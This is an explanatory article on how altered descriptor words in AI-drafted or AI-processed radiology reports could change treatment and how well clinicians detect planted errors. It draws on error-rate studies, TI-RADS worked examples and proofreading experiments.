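# Can clinicians notice small changes to the diagnostic wording of AI-assisted reports?

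## How report wording reaches a treatment decision, and where it can change

A radiology report is the written account of a medical imaging examination, such as an X-ray, a computed tomography (CT) scan or a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading these images, writes or approves the report for the clinician who ordered the examination. The report's two main parts are the findings, which describe what the radiologist saw ("6 mm nodule in the right upper lobe, unchanged since last year"), and the impression, which gives the radiologist's conclusion ("Stable right lung nodule"). The clinician who treats the patient may never open the images, so a decision to operate or to wait can depend on a few words in the report.

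Many of those words are descriptors, meaning words, phrases or numbers that describe a finding's size, side, shape, severity, certainty or change over time. In the example above, "6 mm", "right" and "stable" are descriptors of the finding, "nodule". An altered descriptor is one that has become wrong, by accident or on purpose, in a sentence that still reads as plausible. Replacing "stable" with "enlarging" would produce an altered descriptor, but an obvious error such as "stapled" doesn't count because any reader would notice it.

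AI systems now draft some reports and process others after a radiologist has signed them, so their wording can change at more points. This raises the question of whether the people handling them would notice. The question comes from *When Background Matters*, a paper on attacks against AI models that interpret medical images. In it, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) claim that minor changes to key descriptors can lead to severe misdiagnoses and that the attack is stealthy enough to deceive human experts. However, their human evaluation used ratings by three medical interns supervised by a senior expert, and it did not test whether a clinician who expects an ordinary report would notice anything wrong.

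### From the image to the signature

Suppose the patient with the nodule comes back for a follow-up CT scan. In a department that uses AI for reporting, the new report may begin as an AI draft, which is text an AI system writes for a clinician to correct and sign. The draft usually comes from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write, summarise or check a report. For example, an LLM can propose an impression from the findings about the nodule.

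*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies of such systems. In 61 of them the system wrote a report from the images, in 29 it drafted or structured report text, and in 11 it wrote an impression or diagnostic conclusion from existing text. A system that works from images can misjudge them, while one that works from written findings can write "progressive" even when the findings give two identical measurements taken a year apart.

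The review separates omission errors, where the report misses a clinically relevant finding, from commission errors, where it includes a finding that nothing in the image supports. Its most concrete figures come from a large 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, in which readers judged chest X-ray reports written by radiologists and AI reports that no radiologist had yet corrected. The readers marked false findings in 11.3% of their ratings of AI reports (971 of 8,580) and 9.7% of their ratings of radiologists' reports (831 of 8,580). They marked missing findings in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. Because the 8,580 ratings include repeated ratings of the same reports, one bad report can count several times, and the percentages are not the share of patients with a wrong report.

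On these numbers, the AI drafts were slightly worse than the radiologists' reports, and both contained errors. The size of the gap is unreliable, because Huang and colleagues judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias (72 were at high risk and 14 at serious risk) and rated the certainty of the safety evidence as very low. Readers' approval is also a poor guide to safety. In another study they reviewed, by Tanno and colleagues, at least half of the raters found the AI report as good as the clinician's or better in 77.7% of 300 cases from one dataset and 56.1% of 303 from another. Yet some reports of both kinds contained clinically significant errors.

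Omission and commission concern whole findings, so none of these percentages measures how often descriptors are altered. A draft that mentions the nodule but puts it in the wrong lung fits neither category well, and raters might classify it differently.

The radiologist next compares the draft with the images and edits it. The known hazard at this step is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might measure the nodule at 9 mm but leave the draft's "6 mm" in place. A later section covers reader experiments that test how strong this effect is in radiology. Radiologists do change drafts. In a study of impression drafting by Serapio and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues also reviewed, editing a model's draft took 18.29 seconds, compared with 12.20 for the radiologist baseline, and readers changed 12.32 words,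 compared with 5.74. These word counts don't show whether readers changed the words that were wrong.

Editing also introduces new errors. Many radiologists dictate their reports to speech recognition software, which chooses among real words, so a spelling check doesn't catch its mistakes. *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* compared 300 speech-recognition reports with 300 dictated and transcribed reports at a multilingual South African teaching hospital. Researchers found errors in 25.6% of the speech-recognition reports and 9.3% of the transcribed ones, and judged that 9.6% and 2.3%, respectively, contained a clinically significant error. One of their examples is "bowel" and "bile", which matters because bowel disease and biliary disease call for different investigations.

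A far larger audit found lower figures. In *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software* (Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, 2015), 13 medical transcriptionists proofread a random 5% of each radiologist's signed reports every month for 40 months. Of 213,977 reports, 9.7% contained an error and 1.9% contained a "material" one. The transcriptionists counted an error as material when they could not readily work out what the radiologist had meant. That test detects garbled sentences but is nearly useless for altered descriptors, because "the nodule is stable" has a clear meaning whether or not the nodule has grown. Plausible wrong words may therefore occur in more than 1.9% of reports.

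Corrections are the best clue to which words go wrong most often. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* compared preliminary reports by residents (radiologists in training) with the versions their supervisors had proofread. The supervisors changed a median of 4.1 words in reports that averaged 131.1 words. The words they changed most were "one", "none", "right" and "left", and this list hardly varied with the type of scan or the subspecialty. "One" and "none" sound alike to speech recognition software, and confusing them can remove a lesion from the report. The comparison covers only the errors that supervisors caught, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

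Copying is another source of errors. A radiologist reporting a follow-up scan may start from last year's text or from a template with normal findings already filled in. If the earlier report correctly called a nodule "stable" but the nodule has since grown, the new report will be wrong unless someone deletes the word. An AI system given the earlier report as context can repeat the same error.

Review by a second radiologist does not catch every error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, collected 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital where junior radiologists routinely draft reports and senior radiologists review them. Two other senior radiologists then reread the text without the images and confirmed at least one error in 4.6% of the reports. The error categories include a right tibial fracture reported as left, "5 mm"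 recorded as "5 cm", and findings that describe a clear fracture line above an impression that denies a fracture. They also include typing slips and misnumbered lines. The researchers did not grade the errors by clinical impact, so the share that could have harmed a patient is unknown. The count also excludes errors that could be found only by checking the images.

### From the signature to the patient

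When the radiologist signs the report, its text becomes the official record, and later corrections normally go into an addendum, a dated note attached to the original. Report integrity is the assurance that the text has not changed since the radiologist signed it. If the radiologist signed "stable" and the ward's computer displays "progressive", the report has lost its integrity. A report in which the radiologist wrote "progressive" by mistake before signing is wrong, but its integrity is intact. Technical protections such as digital signatures address only the first case.

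The signed report is then typically sent from the radiology department's system to the hospital's electronic health record, and sometimes on to another hospital. Each transfer depends on software that stores, converts and displays text. A fault could deliver the uncorrected draft instead of the signed version, or cut off a line and lose the "no" in "no evidence of progression". A person with access to the draft or the stored record could also change a word deliberately. This section cites no documented case of a software fault or tampering that altered a real patient's report, so it presents both as possibilities and does not estimate how often they happen.

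A surgeon who reads "left" where the radiologist meant "right" sees the same sentence whether the error came from dictation, a language model or an intruder. However, an accidental error often affects only one occurrence of a word and leaves the correct word elsewhere in the report, where an attentive reader can find the contradiction. A deliberate change may not leave a contradiction to find.

The referring clinician is the last human check before treatment. They may have no training in reading the scan, but they have usually examined the patient and may know which knee hurts. An examination offers no comparable help with a lung nodule that causes no symptoms. The harms of uncaught wrong-side errors are well known from surgery. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) list possible harms that include removal of a patient's only functioning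 kidney, amputation on the wrong side and removal of a healthy testicle. Errors about change over time are less obvious. Calling a growing nodule "stable" leads to another year of waiting, with no immediate event to alert anyone to the mistake.

Software may also process the report. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides radiology into nine stages, from ordering an examination to following up the patient, and describes AI tools for each. Some of these tools take finished reports as input. One assigned diagnostic codes to 200 CT and MRI reports of the head and spine, and another tracked overdue follow-up recommendations. An LLM that condenses a patient's file for a busy clinician also works from finished reports. A tool that receives only the text cannot check a descriptor against the image, so if a descriptor is wrongly changed to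 "stable", the error goes into the summary or keeps the patient off the follow-up list. The next radiologist will also use the report as the baseline for comparison.

### How often reports name the wrong side

Left-right errors are the easiest wording changes to count, because there are only two possible words and the order or another sentence in the report often shows which is correct. Published rates still differ more than a hundredfold, mostly because researchers looked for the errors in different places.

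A 2009 study of Massachusetts General Hospital by Sangwaiya and colleagues found error rates at the low end of the range. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists infrequently misidentify body side of lesion*, the researchers found 88 side errors that somebody had noticed and corrected in an addendum among 1,065,322 reports from 2007, fewer than one in 10,000. When they examined 13,821 reports from a single month that contained the words "left" and "right", they found uncorrected side errors in 0.26%. The rates are not directly comparable because the samples differ in make-up, but Sangwaiya said in AuntMinnie's *Side discrepancy errors rare but significant* that most reports of medical error rely on self-reports or surveys and almost certainly underestimate the incidence.

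A manual check of every report finds only the errors that fit the definition used. In *Process improvement for reducing side discrepancies in radiology reports* (2018), reviewers checked 47,876 chest-imaging reports and found 33 (roughly 0.07%) in which the findings and the impression disagreed about the side. This definition excluded reports that consistently named the wrong side.

Weng and colleagues took 10,000 X-ray reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital, all with a doctor's order that named a side. A radiologist checked each report for side errors by comparing it with the order and looking for contradictions within the report. The error rate was 1.20% overall, 0.57% for reports covering a single order and 1.47% for those combining several, as when one radiologist reports a knee, a leg and a pelvis together after an accident. The radiologist did not look at the images and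 classed doubtful cases as correct, so the true rate in this sample could well be higher. For a limb X-ray, about one report in 80 is a reasonable working figure. It should not be applied to all of radiology, because the sample left out every examination whose order did not mention a side. None of these studies set out to count side errors in AI drafts.

In the Massachusetts study, 27 of the 88 corrected errors were in the body of the report, 29 were in the impression, and 32 were in both. In those 32 reports, more than a third of the total, both sections named the same wrong side, so even a careful reader who had only the text would have found no contradiction.

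### The terms for measuring detection

To learn how many errors readers miss, a tester needs reports with known errors. A planted alteration is an error that the tester deliberately adds to a report and logs, to see whether a reader or a program catches it. For example, the tester might change "left" to "right" in a copy of a report.

Suppose a tester alters 50 of 500 reports. A radiologist flags 40 of the 50, so the detection rate, also called sensitivity, is 80%. The radiologist also flags 9 of the 450 unaltered reports, so the false-alarm rate, which equals one minus the specificity, is 2%. Of the 49 flagged reports, 40 were altered, and this share, 82%, is the positive predictive value.

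The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same radiologist, with the same two rates, checked 10,000 reports of which 1.2% had an error, as in the Taiwanese sample, they would flag 96 of the 120 wrong reports and about 198 correct ones. The positive predictive value would drop to 33%, and a colleague who followed up the flags would find no error in about two of every three.

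## Finding the words whose alteration would change care

A tester can't plant every possible error, and a radiologist can't check every word with equal care, so both need to know which words matter most. One approach is to sort errors by kind. *Mammo-FM* (2025), which presents an AI model for breast X-rays, has a list of clinically significant errors for judging AI-written reports. The list includes naming the wrong side and any difference in a finding's size, margins or change over time. It excludes differences in wording that don't change the meaning, but it puts a slightly wrong measurement in the same group as the wrong breast.

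A word's effect on care is a better guide. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) had radiologists compare pairs of chest X-ray reports and mark a "major discrepancy" where the differences could lead a treating physician to different clinical decisions. The same test works on a single word. A researcher can write down the word's most plausible wrong version and ask what the clinician would do after reading each. If the decision would be the same, the word ranks low. Otherwise, its rank depends on how much harm the wrong decision would do and whether the next step in care would reveal the mistake. For example, a doctor who takes a biopsy under ultrasound guidance sees the nodule again, but if nobody orders the biopsy, the nodule goes unseen until the next scan.

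### Seven kinds of descriptor

Adding or removing one short word, such as "no", can reverse a finding. Suppose a patient with a suspected stroke has a head CT, and "no haemorrhage" in the report becomes "haemorrhage". The team would probably withhold a clot-dissolving drug that could have helped. If "haemorrhage" became "no haemorrhage", they might give that drug to someone who is bleeding into the brain. Jeong and colleagues distinguish explicit negation ("no pneumothorax, no pleural effusion") from positive statements of normality ("pleura appear normal"). The positive statement is less vulnerable to a lost word, because without "normal" it becomes a broken sentence that a reader would query.

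Naming the wrong side can send a surgeon to the wrong organ, as when "obstructing stone in the left kidney" becomes "right kidney". Location within an organ matters too. In *ACR Thyroid Imaging, Reporting and Data System (TI-RADS)*, which sets out the American College of Radiology's scoring system for thyroid nodules, Tessler, Middleton and colleagues (2017) want reports on small, highly suspicious nodules to mention whether the nodule touches the windpipe or lies beside the groove that contains a nerve to the voice box, because these positions can complicate surgery. If "adjacent to the groove" becomes "away from the groove", the patient may choose watchful waiting without knowing that a later operation could be harder.

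Changes to a recorded size matter most near a cut-off. Under TI-RADS, a mildly suspicious thyroid nodule qualifies for biopsy at 2.5 cm, so changing "2.6 cm" to "2.4 cm" changes the recommendation from biopsy to follow-up scans, while changing "3.6 cm" to "3.4 cm" does not affect it. Unit errors are much larger but easier to notice. *RadCoT*, a paper on detecting errors in radiology reports, gives the example of a dimension recorded in metres instead of millimetres.

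The shape and margin of a breast mass help separate probable cancers from probably harmless lumps. A "spiculated" mass has spikes radiating from its edge and normally leads to a biopsy. If the word becomes "circumscribed", meaning the edge is well defined, the clinician may order only another scan in a few months.

Severity often determines whether a patient gets an operation or medication. "Severe narrowing of the left carotid artery", one of the main arteries to the brain, may lead to surgery, while "mild narrowing" usually doesn't. A severity word can also stand in for a number. Jeong and colleagues pair "mild cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) with "cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55", the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. If a report gives both the ratio and the adjective, a reader can check one against the other.

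The certainty expressed in a diagnosis affects whether the clinician acts at once or orders another test. "Possible liver metastasis" would usually prompt an MRI scan or a biopsy, but "definite liver metastasis" could lead a surgeon to cancel an operation meant to cure the patient. Small shifts in certainty are hard to judge because radiologists' hedges overlap in meaning. Jeong and colleagues treat "consistent with" and "likely represents" as expressing roughly the same confidence.

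Doctors judge whether a treatment is working partly by what has changed since the last scan. If "stable" becomes "enlarging", an oncologist may stop a drug that is controlling a tumour. The opposite alteration can keep a patient on a drug that has failed. Whether "stable" is wrong can also depend on which earlier scan the radiologist used for comparison. Tessler and colleagues define significant growth of a thyroid nodule as an increase of at least 20% and 2 mm in two or more dimensions, or of at least 50% in volume. A nodule that measures 10 mm in every dimension, then 11 mm a year later and 12 mm the year after, meets neither test when each scan is compared with the previous one, but meets both when the third scan is compared with the first. Tessler and colleagues therefore advise radiologists to review older measurements as well as the latest ones.

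Judging by these examples, the wrong side before an operation and a negated emergency finding rank highest because the harm is quick and often permanent. Severity and change over time come next because an error in either can leave a patient on the wrong treatment for months. Size, shape and margin matter much more near a cut-off than elsewhere. Certainty usually comes last because a doubtful finding tends to lead to another test that can correct the report. This order is a judgement about how errors affect decisions and is not based on injury counts. A cancer centre could reasonably put change over time first.

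Some of the words that most often go wrong are also ones whose alteration would change care. The words that supervisors corrected most in residents' reports concern negation and left or right side. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* found that almost the same words were the most frequent errors in structured reports, which had fewer errors overall. A department that wants more word pairs to rank could start with an existing collection, such as the Stanford dictionary of substituted terms described in a later section.

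### One thyroid nodule, word by word

Thyroid nodules are a good worked example because TI-RADS turns descriptors into points and points into a recommendation. Ultrasound finds nodules in up to 68% of adults, according to Tessler and colleagues, and most are benign. TI-RADS is meant to identify those that need fine-needle aspiration, a biopsy that draws out cells through a thin needle.

The radiologist chooses one feature each for composition, echogenicity (how bright the nodule looks on ultrasound), shape and margin, plus every type of echogenic focus (bright spot) that applies. Each feature carries points, and the total sets a level from TR1 (benign) to TR5 (highly suspicious). A nodule with 3 points is TR3, one with 4 to 6 is TR4, and one with 7 or more is TR5. The chart recommends biopsy from 2.5 cm for TR3, 1.5 cm for TR4 and 1.0 cm for TR5. For smaller nodules, it recommends follow-up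 scans from 1.5 cm, 1.0 cm and 0.5 cm, respectively.

A hypothetical 1.2 cm nodule in the right lobe is solid (2 points), hypoechoic, meaning darker than the surrounding thyroid tissue (2), taller than wide (3), smooth (0) and free of echogenic foci (0). Its 7 points place it in TR5, and it is large enough for a biopsy. *The 2017 ACR TI-RADS*, a pictorial essay, includes an ultrasound image of a nodule with the same scored features. If "taller than wide" becomes "wider than tall", the 1.2 cm nodule loses 3 points and drops to TR4, where biopsy starts at 1.5 cm, so the recommendation changes from biopsy to follow-up.

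Applying the same chart to the nodule's other descriptors gives the following results.

| Change to the report | Points | Level | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | TR5 | Biopsy |
| "taller than wide" to "wider than tall" | 4 | TR4 | Follow-up scans |
| "solid" to "mixed cystic and solid" | 6 | TR4 | Follow-up scans |
| "solid" to "spongiform" | 0 | TR1 | No biopsy or follow-up |
| "hypoechoic" to "isoechoic" | 6 | TR4 | Follow-up scans |
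| "smooth" to "ill-defined" | 7 | TR5 | Biopsy |
| "smooth" to "irregular" | 9 | TR5 | Biopsy |
| "1.2 cm" to "0.9 cm" | 7 | TR5 | Follow-up scans |
| "right lobe" to "left lobe" | 7 | TR5 | Biopsy, possibly of the wrong nodule |

The change to "spongiform" does the most damage to the recommendation, more than the change to the shape. The word describes a nodule made up mostly of tiny cysts, and under the chart's rules, radiologists add no further points once they have chosen it, so the other descriptors no longer count. Changing the side can also affect care but doesn't change the score, so a department can't rank descriptors by points alone.

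The biopsy recommendation is also fragile because the nodule has the minimum score for TR5, so losing even 1 point cancels the biopsy. If it also had punctate echogenic foci (tiny bright spots worth 3 points), the total would be 10, and changing the shape would leave 7 points and the same recommendation. The change would make no difference to a 1.6 cm nodule either, since a TR4 nodule of that size qualifies for biopsy anyway. For a TR5 nodule, then, changing "taller" to "wider" cancels the biopsy only if the total is 7 to 9 points and the size is at least 1.0 cm but under 1.5 cm. A word list that simply marks "taller than wide" as dangerous would overstate the risk for some nodules and miss "solid" and "hypoechoic" in others.

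Losing the biopsy delays the diagnosis, but the patient should still get follow-up scans, which Tessler and colleagues recommend at one, two, three and five years for TR4 nodules. If the next radiologist rescores the nodule, the biopsy comes about a year late. If that radiologist copies the old description, the nodule stays at TR4, and imaging can stop after five years provided its size hasn't changed. The delay matters because, in the partial database analysis that Tessler and colleagues used, at least 20% of TR5 nodules were cancers, compared with 5% to 20% of TR4 nodules. But many small thyroid cancers grow slowly, and a clinician may order a biopsy regardless of the score. The altered shape therefore ranks well below a wrong-side operation.

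Ovarian scoring depends on single features in the same way. *Improving O-RADS Risk Stratification from Ultrasound Reports* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to extract features from reports and a rule-based program to assign a risk category from them. The best combination made only three errors in 390 lesions. In one, the LLM missed an irregular shape, so the program put the lesion in category 2 instead of category 3. In another, the LLM missed information about ascites (fluid in the abdomen), so the program put the lesion in category 3 instead of category 5.

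### What could expose an altered word

A reader can discover an altered descriptor only if something contradicts it. The contradicting evidence may be elsewhere in the report, in the patient's other records, or only in the image.

If the thyroid report now has "wider than tall" but still has "7 points, TR5, biopsy recommended", the listed features add up to only 4 points, and anyone who knows the scoring chart can find the mismatch without opening the scan. The measurements may help too, since a nodule that is 12 mm from front to back and 9 mm across should not be wider than tall. They aren't conclusive, because Tessler and colleagues note that the reported dimensions of a nodule lying at an angle may differ from those used to judge its shape. Breast imaging allows a similar check through BI-RADS, the category system on which TI-RADS is modelled. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational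 Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), researchers used an LLM to check whether the BI-RADS category in a draft matched the findings it described.

However, a reader can't tell from a mismatch alone which part is wrong, and accidental mismatches are common. Tan and colleagues had experts assign an ovarian risk category from the text of each report, without the images. The category in the original report agreed with theirs for 342 of 390 lesions, or 87.7%. For most of the other 48, the original category overstated the risk. With about one lesion in eight having a questionable category, a reader who notices a mismatch may assume it is a routine scoring error and not suspect the descriptor. The rate could differ elsewhere, since all these reports came from one Chinese hospital and the two experts initially disagreed on 25 of 404 lesions.

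A report also has to contain both the descriptors and the TI-RADS level before the two can conflict. *American College of Radiology Thyroid Imaging Reporting and Data System standardises reporting* compared 65 thyroid ultrasound reports from before the adoption of TI-RADS with 65 from after it. The share with no description of shape fell from 69.2% to 16.9%, and the share with no TI-RADS level fell from 64.6% to 27.7%. More than a quarter of the later reports therefore still had no level to check the descriptors against.

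The patient's other records can reveal an error that nothing else in the report contradicts. *RadCoT* gives the example of an abdominal CT report that describes a uterus in a male patient. The order form may name the other knee, or last year's report may give a different size. For the thyroid nodule, an earlier scan report that described it as taller than wide would help. But someone has to open that record and decide whether the difference is an error, a real change in the nodule or a disagreement between readers.

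Disagreement is a realistic explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted ACR TI-RADS and Bethesda-like Risk Prediction for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules*, two radiologists scored the same 52 nodules. One put 13 at TR3 and 25 at TR4, and the other put 10 and 28, so they disagreed on at least three. Readings of individual features can vary more. *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules on the Ultrasound Console* reports a kappa of 0.19 for "hypoechoic" and −0.08 for "lobulated or irregular", where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Those figures concern an AI system's classifications and don't show how often two radiologists would differ, but they show how weak a clue a changed feature can be. Shape should be a better clue, since Tessler and colleagues say a taller-than-wide nodule is usually obvious on sight.

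Now suppose that the score, level and recommendation in the thyroid report change along with the shape, so that it reads "wider than tall, 4 points, TR4, follow-up in one year". The report no longer contradicts itself, and if this is the patient's first thyroid scan, no earlier record contradicts it either. After these four small edits, even a careful reader would have to check the image to find the error.

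This can happen without an attacker. An LLM that misjudges the shape while drafting may then write a score that matches its mistake. A template that calculates the total from the chosen features will always produce a matching score. Tessler and colleagues designed TI-RADS to work well in such templates, which prevent addition errors. But automatic scoring also removes the mismatch that might have exposed a wrong shape. A department that adopts it gets consistent reports but relies more on someone checking the features against the scan.

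### How ordinary variation hides small changes

Clinicians read reports by many radiologists, who describe the same finding in different ways. Jeong and colleagues grouped these differences by how reports are organised, how completely they list normal findings, how much detail they give, and what language they use for terms, hedges and negation. For example, one radiologist might write "cardiomegaly" where another writes "enlarged cardiac silhouette", and "worrisome for" means much the same as "concerning for".

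To measure the effect of such differences, the researchers had an LLM rewrite chest X-ray reports in 12 ways while trying to preserve the clinical meaning. Thirteen radiologists helped judge 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. They rated 89.4% of the pairs equivalent and found a minor discrepancy in 9.4%. The other six pairs (1.2%) had a major discrepancy that could change a clinical decision. In 92.7% of the pairs, the rewritten report seemed at least as realistic as the original.

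A report can change a great deal without affecting care, but swapping two adjectives in the thyroid example cancels a biopsy, so the amount of changed text is a poor guide to danger. Clinicians have good reason to ignore differences in phrasing, and that habit could make them less likely to notice a change to a word that matters. This is an inference, because Jeong and colleagues studied how reporting style affects automated scores for AI-written reports and did not test whether anyone notices an altered descriptor. Their reports also covered only chest X-rays.

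Deciding whether a difference matters can be hard even with both versions side by side. The radiologists were unanimous about clinical equivalence in 68.5% of the pairs, and in 11 pairs three radiologists gave three different answers. A clinician on a ward normally sees only one version and doesn't know that another exists.

Automated scores can also change when a report's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. In one example, a scoring method called GREEN gave an AI-written report 0.833 when compared with the radiologist's original, but 0 when compared with a shorter version that meant the same thing. Both versions included a stable granuloma (a small area of old inflammation) that the AI report had missed, and they differed only in how they worded the normal findings.

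Official vocabulary also changes. According to Applied Radiation Oncology's *ACR Releases BI-RADS® v2025 Manual*, the latest edition changed some terms for shape and margin to reduce ambiguity. A breast report written under the new edition may therefore differ from last year's even though the breast hasn't changed. Standard terms make stray wording easier to spot, but they help less when the altered wording comes from the same approved list, as "wider than tall" does.

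Reporting style also affects how much evidence a reader has for checking a descriptor. Jeong and colleagues give "pulmonary nodule in the right upper lobe anterior segment" and "right lung pulmonary nodule" as two acceptable levels of detail. If "right" becomes "left" in the detailed version, "anterior segment" still fits, because the left upper lobe has one too. If the detailed version names the middle lobe instead, the same change describes an impossible location, because only the right lung has a middle lobe. Some radiologists put comparisons with earlier scans in both the findings and the impression, and others in only one. When "stable" appears only once and the report gives no earlier measurement, changing it to "enlarging" leaves no contradiction in the text.

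## What clinicians catch when they check the text alone

A contradiction in a report protects the patient only if the reader notices it. Researchers have measured how well doctors find planted errors in text, but most of them knew they were looking for errors. The results therefore apply more to careful proofreading than to a busy surgeon reading a report to decide whether to operate.

### How many planted errors proofreaders find

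*Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Gertz et al., 2024) describes the most direct test, run at University Hospital Cologne in Germany. The researchers collected 200 radiology reports, planted 150 errors in 100 of them and left the rest unaltered. Six radiologists then looked for the errors: two seniors, two attending physicians (qualified specialists) and two residents. GPT-4, an LLM made by OpenAI, also looked for them.

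According to *Can GPT-4 Enhance Radiology Workflows by Proofreading Reports?*, a summary of the study, 89 of the reports described X-rays and 111 described CT or MRI scans. A radiology resident planted up to three errors in each altered report. The errors were omissions, insertions, spelling errors, side confusion (such as "right" for "left") and other mistakes such as wrong dates and units. Three readers checked the reports for accuracy, and the researchers scored only the planted errors.

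The senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors on average, and the attending physicians and residents each found 80.0%. GPT-4 found 82.7%. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* also breaks the rates down by type of scan, and the seniors' advantage over the other radiologists was slightly larger for CT and MRI.

| Reader | All errors | X-ray reports | CT and MRI reports |
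|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 89.3% | 86% | 92% |
| Attending physicians | 80.0% | 78% | 81% |
| Residents | 80.0% | 77% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 82.7% | 85% | 81% |

Each grade had only two readers, so these averages are weak evidence about the effect of experience. One senior found 142 of the 150 errors (94.7%), so the other must have found about 126 (84%), close to the attending physicians' average.

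Side confusion is the error category closest to an altered descriptor. The seniors found 91% of these errors, the residents 89% and GPT-4 78%. Diagnostic Imaging reports that GPT-4 did significantly worse than both seniors and residents, while *Can GPT-4 Enhance Radiology Workflows by Proofreading Reports?* reports a significant difference only from the best radiologist.

A proofreader can find a swapped side only where something else in the report contradicts it, so a rate near 90% suggests that most of the planted swaps left such a clue. The rate doesn't show that radiologists would find nine in ten of the side errors that occur in practice, because some of those leave no clue.

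The readers also raised false alarms. GPT-4 flagged eight of the unaltered reports, or 8%, and the radiologists' results did not differ significantly from that. At GPT-4's detection and false-alarm rates, a department proofreading the 10,000 reports in the earlier example, 120 of them wrong, would find about 99 of the wrong reports and mistakenly flag about 790 others, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

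The radiologists' mean reading times ranged from 43.2 seconds per report for attending physicians to 66.6 seconds for residents. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds, but Jonathan Kottlors, the study's senior author, described the study as "proof-of-concept" in AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT-4 matches radiologists in flagging errors on reports*. A later section covers newer LLM results, including a clear failure reported in Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues' *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (2026).

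Telling whether a text contains an error is easier than locating the error. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) had two doctors read 569 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error. About half the texts in the full collection had an error, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. One doctor judged correctly whether there was an error in 79.6% of the texts, and the other in 71.6%. When they also had to identify the wrong sentence, their scores fell to 65.9% and 66.8%, respectively.

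The gap means that in about one text in seven, the first doctor correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong sentence. A clinician who did the same with a radiology report might query a correct measurement and miss that the report names the wrong side of the body. The planted errors were wrong diagnoses, treatments and similar mistakes, so the scores don't directly measure how well clinicians notice changes to descriptors. In the texts taken from real hospital notes, each error also had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and a short radiology report usually contains fewer such clues.

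*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) gave its readers the most help, because they had the correct report beside the altered one. The paper is mainly about software that grades AI-written reports. To test the software, the researchers took 100 reports on CT scans of the chest or abdomen and had an LLM rewrite each one three times, planting between zero and seven errors in each version. Two of four board-certified radiologists compared each of the 300 versions with the original report and logged every error they saw. They compared only the texts, not the images, and did not know which errors had been planted.

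The radiologists logged an average of 1.3 errors per read in versions with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in versions with three or four, and 4.2 in versions with five to seven. In the 16 versions with no planted errors, they logged three errors in 32 reads, an average of 0.1 per read.

On average, the radiologists logged 70% to 84% as many errors as the LLM had planted. This only approximates a detection rate, because a logged error might not be a planted one, and a radiologist might count two related planted errors as one. The shortfall is still notable, because anyone comparing the two texts line by line could in principle have found every change. The radiologists also had good reason to keep looking, since all but 16 of the 300 versions contained planted errors.

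### Why readers judged many planted errors harmless

The radiologists in this experiment also marked whether each error would change the patient's management or follow-up. The researchers had intended every error they inserted to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the 1,582 errors they logged as clinically significant.

Hallucinations (findings in the altered version but not in the original) made up 57% of the logged errors, and the radiologists judged 71% of them insignificant. Corbière and colleagues explain that an added finding is often benign. An invented simple cyst in a kidney, for example, would normally need no treatment or further scan.

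But this explains only part of the result. The published percentages imply that the radiologists also judged about 71% of the other errors insignificant. The other errors included errors of certainty (14% of all logged errors), omissions (9%), and wrong severities, locations, measurements and comparisons with earlier scans (2% to 6% each). So altered descriptors also often seemed harmless to the radiologists who spotted them.

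One likely reason is that a descriptor's importance depends on the finding it describes. Corbière and colleagues illustrate their grading software with two reports that disagree about whether wear in the thoracic spine is stable or worsening. The software counts this as a routine error. The same disagreement about a lung nodule could delay a cancer diagnosis.

Radiologists also disagree about what counts as an error, especially a significant one. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a statistic that equals 1 when two readers rank the reports identically by number of errors and is near 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. It also varied by type of error, from 0.82 for wrong measurements to 0.42 for wrong comparisons with earlier scans. The 0.42 is based on only eight examinations and could be due to chance, but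 readers would plausibly find it easier to agree that two numbers conflict than that a word such as "stable" is wrong.

A clinician can notice an altered word and still do nothing about it. Experiments that count every error a clinician logs as a success therefore overstate how often clinicians would call someone about an error.

### When readers have no reason to expect an error

The readers in Cologne knew they were looking for errors, and half of their reports contained at least one. The share may be nearer 1% in routine work. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers themselves warned that the readers may have tried harder because they knew someone was observing them, and that deliberate errors don't reflect the full variety of real ones.

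There is evidence from image reading that rarity itself makes people miss things. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of a hospital breast-screening service. They spread the mammograms over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

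Most of the cancers missed in routine work were visible enough to find. In the test session, all six radiologists found seven of those 15 cancers, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. They also had a higher false alarm rate in the test session (27%) than in routine work (20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

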